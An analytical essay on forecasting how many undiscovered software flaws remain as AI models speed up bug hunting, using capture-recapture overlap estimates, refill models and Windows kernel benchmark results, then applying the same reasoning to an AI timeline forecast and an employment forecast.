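These figures omit some discoveries. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

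Nobody has added up the effort behind the finds, but the number of people credited is one substitute. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 2.6 times as many credited finders in public records from January to October 2026 as a year earlier, and 2.1 times as many flaws. The yield per finder therefore fell by about a fifth. But this may be because the average finder had less experience or less time, since newcomers received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Counting people also understates the effort of someone who runs a hundred AI agents overnight.

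The share of reports that turn out to be real can also mislead. At cURL this share fell and then recovered, and the stock of flaws explains neither change. According to the news site LWN, lead developer Daniel Stenberg estimated that it had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30. The cause was a flood of worthless AI-written reports, many probably sent in the hope of a reward. Stenberg writes in *Approaching zero bugs? (2026)* that the share recovered after the project stopped paying rewards, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

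An experiment can hold effort constant. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search the same 12 components of Windows. Each model could write 3 million tokens per component. The table shows how many new flaws three of the models found with each successive million tokens.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
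|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |

Grok had nearly exhausted the flaws it could find, but others remained. By the end, 11 of its 12 reports added no new flaw, yet GPT-6 Sol found 43 more in the same components with its last million tokens. A forecaster therefore needs results from a different searcher before drawing conclusions about the whole stock.

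The severity of the flaws being found has not clearly fallen. METR found that severe flaws had generally increased less than minor ones, as they would if searchers were running out of serious flaws. But in its cURL figures, the share of low-severity flaws fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. Lbath and colleagues found that the share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. The rise also appears when they compare the same organisations and the same types of flaw, so a change in who publishes the records does not explain it.

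### Estimate what is unseen from overlap

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another team, working separately, finds 30. Six flaws are on both lists. The second team therefore found 6 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the flaws in the program, the total is 30/0.15 = 200. In general,

**total ≈ (first list × second list)/overlap**

The two lists contain 64 different flaws, so about 136 are still unseen. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. The teams might easily have shared four flaws by chance, which would imply a total of 300, or nine, which would imply 133.

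The formula assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. Teams with similar methods find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If their methods can detect only 50 of the 200 flaws, teams that find 40 and 30 of them will share about 24, and the formula gives a total of 50. The estimate is too high when the teams look in different places. If one concentrates on network code and the other on image files, they may share only two flaws, and the estimate rises to 600.

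Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, show how similar AI models can be. They tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that their company's AI system had already found, and told the models which files to examine. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others. If the models had had the same success rates but no shared strengths or weaknesses, there would probably have been no flaws that all ten found or all ten missed.

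Much of the similarity comes from programming languages. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Two models with exactly these rates, and nothing else in common, would each find 50 flaws and share about 31. The formula would then give 82 flaws instead of 95. Estimating each language separately corrects this error, but a forecaster can correct only for similarities that someone has noticed.

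The Windows experiment is a more realistic check. The models examined components of a December 2025 version, and Microsoft's updates fixed 228 flaws in those components between January and September 2026. The models found 58 of these, or about 25%. They also found 70 flaws that were still unfixed in September. If they found the same share of the unfixed flaws, there were about 275 in total.

Comparing the models only with one another gives a lower estimate. The models found unfixed flaws 110 times, counting a flaw once for each model that found it, and in 56 of those cases another model had found the same flaw. This suggests that the models together had found about half of the unfixed flaws, which puts the total at roughly 138. But when Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol again with different analysis tools, the number of known unfixed flaws rose to 146, so this estimate was too low, as one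 would expect from models that miss similar flaws. The estimate of 275 could be too high if the unfixed flaws were easier for the models to find than the fixed ones.

The stock looks smaller when it includes only serious flaws. Of the models' finds, 64 could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges, and by September Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw in 48 of those cases. Its updates had therefore fixed most of the serious flaws that the models could find. Of the 70 finds that could only crash the computer, 50 still worked.

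Before AI, different people seldom found the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. This could mean the stock of flaws was very large or people searched in very different ways. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks. If such coincidences become common, the stock may be shrinking, but a simpler explanation is that everyone is searching with similar AI models.

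### Are software flaws finite in practice?

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, 180 of them rated high severity. Its announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, says that "the defects are finite" and that developers will be able to find them all.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) argues that flaws are infinite, using a program that writes a new module containing five security flaws every time it runs. The program starts with 11 flaws, so after k runs there are 11 + 5k, with no upper limit. This proves that the flaws in all possible software are infinite, but it has little bearing on Mozilla's claim, because any one version of Firefox contains a finite amount of code and therefore a finite number of flaws that developers can fix separately.

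The number of flaws matters in practice. The security researcher Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse, so that each fix makes software noticeably safer, or so dense that one more fix makes almost no difference. Earlier evidence was mixed. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security audits, reports of flaws already present when the study period began declined over seven and a half years. In two popular web servers, flaws continued to be found at a roughly steady rate.

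Disclosed flaws in all software reached 89,749 in January to October 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier, and the monthly number was still growing in October. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion so far. But the surge does not show whether the remaining stock is large or small, because a much faster search would produce a surge at first in either case. What happens next depends partly on how quickly programmers add new flaws.

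### Measure refill and look for substitutes

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation (2026)* describes the stock of undiscovered flaws with the equation

change in stock = new flaws − flaws found − flaws removed unnoticed

The last term covers cases such as developers deleting old code without knowing it was flawed. The number of flaws found is proportional to the number remaining. The stock of flaws eventually runs out unless programmers keep adding new ones.

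Suppose a program has 500 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 100 a year, and searchers find 20% of the stock each year. Searchers then find 100 a year, so the stock stays level. Now suppose AI raises the share they find to 60%. The table shows what happens if programmers keep adding 100 flaws a year, and what happens if AI-written code doubles that to 200. It leaves out flaws that are removed without anyone noticing them.

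| Year after AI arrives | Found, with 100 new flaws a year | Found, with 200 new flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 180 | 240 |
| 3 | 132 | 216 |
| 4 | 113 | 206 |
| Eventually | 100 | 200 |

If programmers add 100 new flaws a year, the number found each year triples and then returns to its old level. The stock settles at 167 flaws, a third of its original size. After the surge, the number found depends on how many flaws programmers add, however good the search becomes. A forecaster who extrapolates from the first year will predict far too many finds, and one who sees the fall may wrongly conclude that the flaws are running out.

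A forecaster can use the ages of newly found flaws to estimate how fast the stock refills. If searchers had nearly emptied the old stock, most new finds would be in recent code. Lbath and colleagues found that old flaws have instead made up a growing share of finds so far, and that severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often in July–October 2026 as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, however, they know the age of only 2 to 3% of flaws.

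Refill can also change. Android's developers have moved to programming languages that prevent many memory errors, and the share of Android's security flaws involving such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Mozilla warns that AI-assisted programming could make software too complex for people to understand, which could increase refill.

Even if searchers found every hidden flaw, attackers could still use known flaws that users haven't fixed. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Forecasting the number of attacks therefore requires knowing how fast organisations install fixes, as well as how many flaws are left to find.

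### Testing an AI timeline forecast

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030. Physical limits suggest that evolution used at most 10^45 arithmetic operations to produce the human brain's way of learning. AI developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations in total. Erdil assumes that each further factor of ten is equally likely to produce an algorithm as good as the brain's, and that total computing will grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, this growth covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten remaining before 10^45, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong.

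The expected limit on spending affects this forecast mainly after 2030. If total computing kept growing at the same pace, the 2030s would add five or six factors of ten, or 35 to 40 percentage points. If annual spending stopped growing in 2030 and chips improved by 40% a year, the decade would add slightly less than two factors of ten, or about 12 points. The forecast doesn't separate the thousandfold increase into higher spending and cheaper computing.

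Erdil's assumption implies that researchers need ten times as much computing for each equal increase in the chance of success. The best check would be a record of how much computing each improvement in training methods took, how large the improvement was, and how much computing went into failed attempts, but outsiders do not have this record.

If two AI companies independently discovered most of the same methods, few others would be within their reach. But the companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders can't compare them. The companies also read the same published research, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate of how many methods remain too low.

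The 10% figure is weakest in how it accounts for refill and substitutes. Erdil notes that developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, and that this should raise the chance significantly, but gives no number. AI now helps with the search for algorithms, and the AI Futures Project expects it to match the best human researchers in 2027, so 10% by 2030 looks much too low. A better estimate would require data on how much extra computing power replaces a given improvement in algorithms.

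### Testing an employment forecast

Erdil criticises a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu used one estimate that language models could affect 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, and another that automation would pay for itself in 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%, which implies that people would still do more than 95% of their present tasks after ten years.

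The percentage of tasks that AI could affect and the percentage of those in which automation would pay for itself both describe early AI systems, and the second figure, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision. Neither percentage has an upper limit below 100%, so the share of work that AI takes over could grow almost 22-fold. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation paid for itself in 70% of those, AI would take over 42% of tasks. The forecast requires measuring both percentages the same way each year.

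If companies are running out of easy tasks to automate, each further task should cost more to automate. If the remaining human work is getting worse, as the experience of former call centre staff suggests, displaced workers should earn less in their next jobs. Testing this would take records that follow individual workers between jobs and data on companies' spending on automation projects, including failed ones.

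If employers and workers separately listed the tasks that AI has taken over in the same workplaces, the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate how many tasks both had missed. Both groups would probably notice a chatbot that answers customers and overlook AI that saves a few minutes on a report, so the estimate would be too low. No two such lists define a task in the same way.

The forecast starts from a fixed list of tasks and leaves out new ones, as well as the possibility that customers will spend their savings from automation on services provided by people. It needs a yearly count of new tasks and a test of whether AI could already do each one when it appeared. The results could reverse the forecast, because new human tasks equal to about 0.5% of the existing total each year would be enough to replace the 4.6% lost over ten years.
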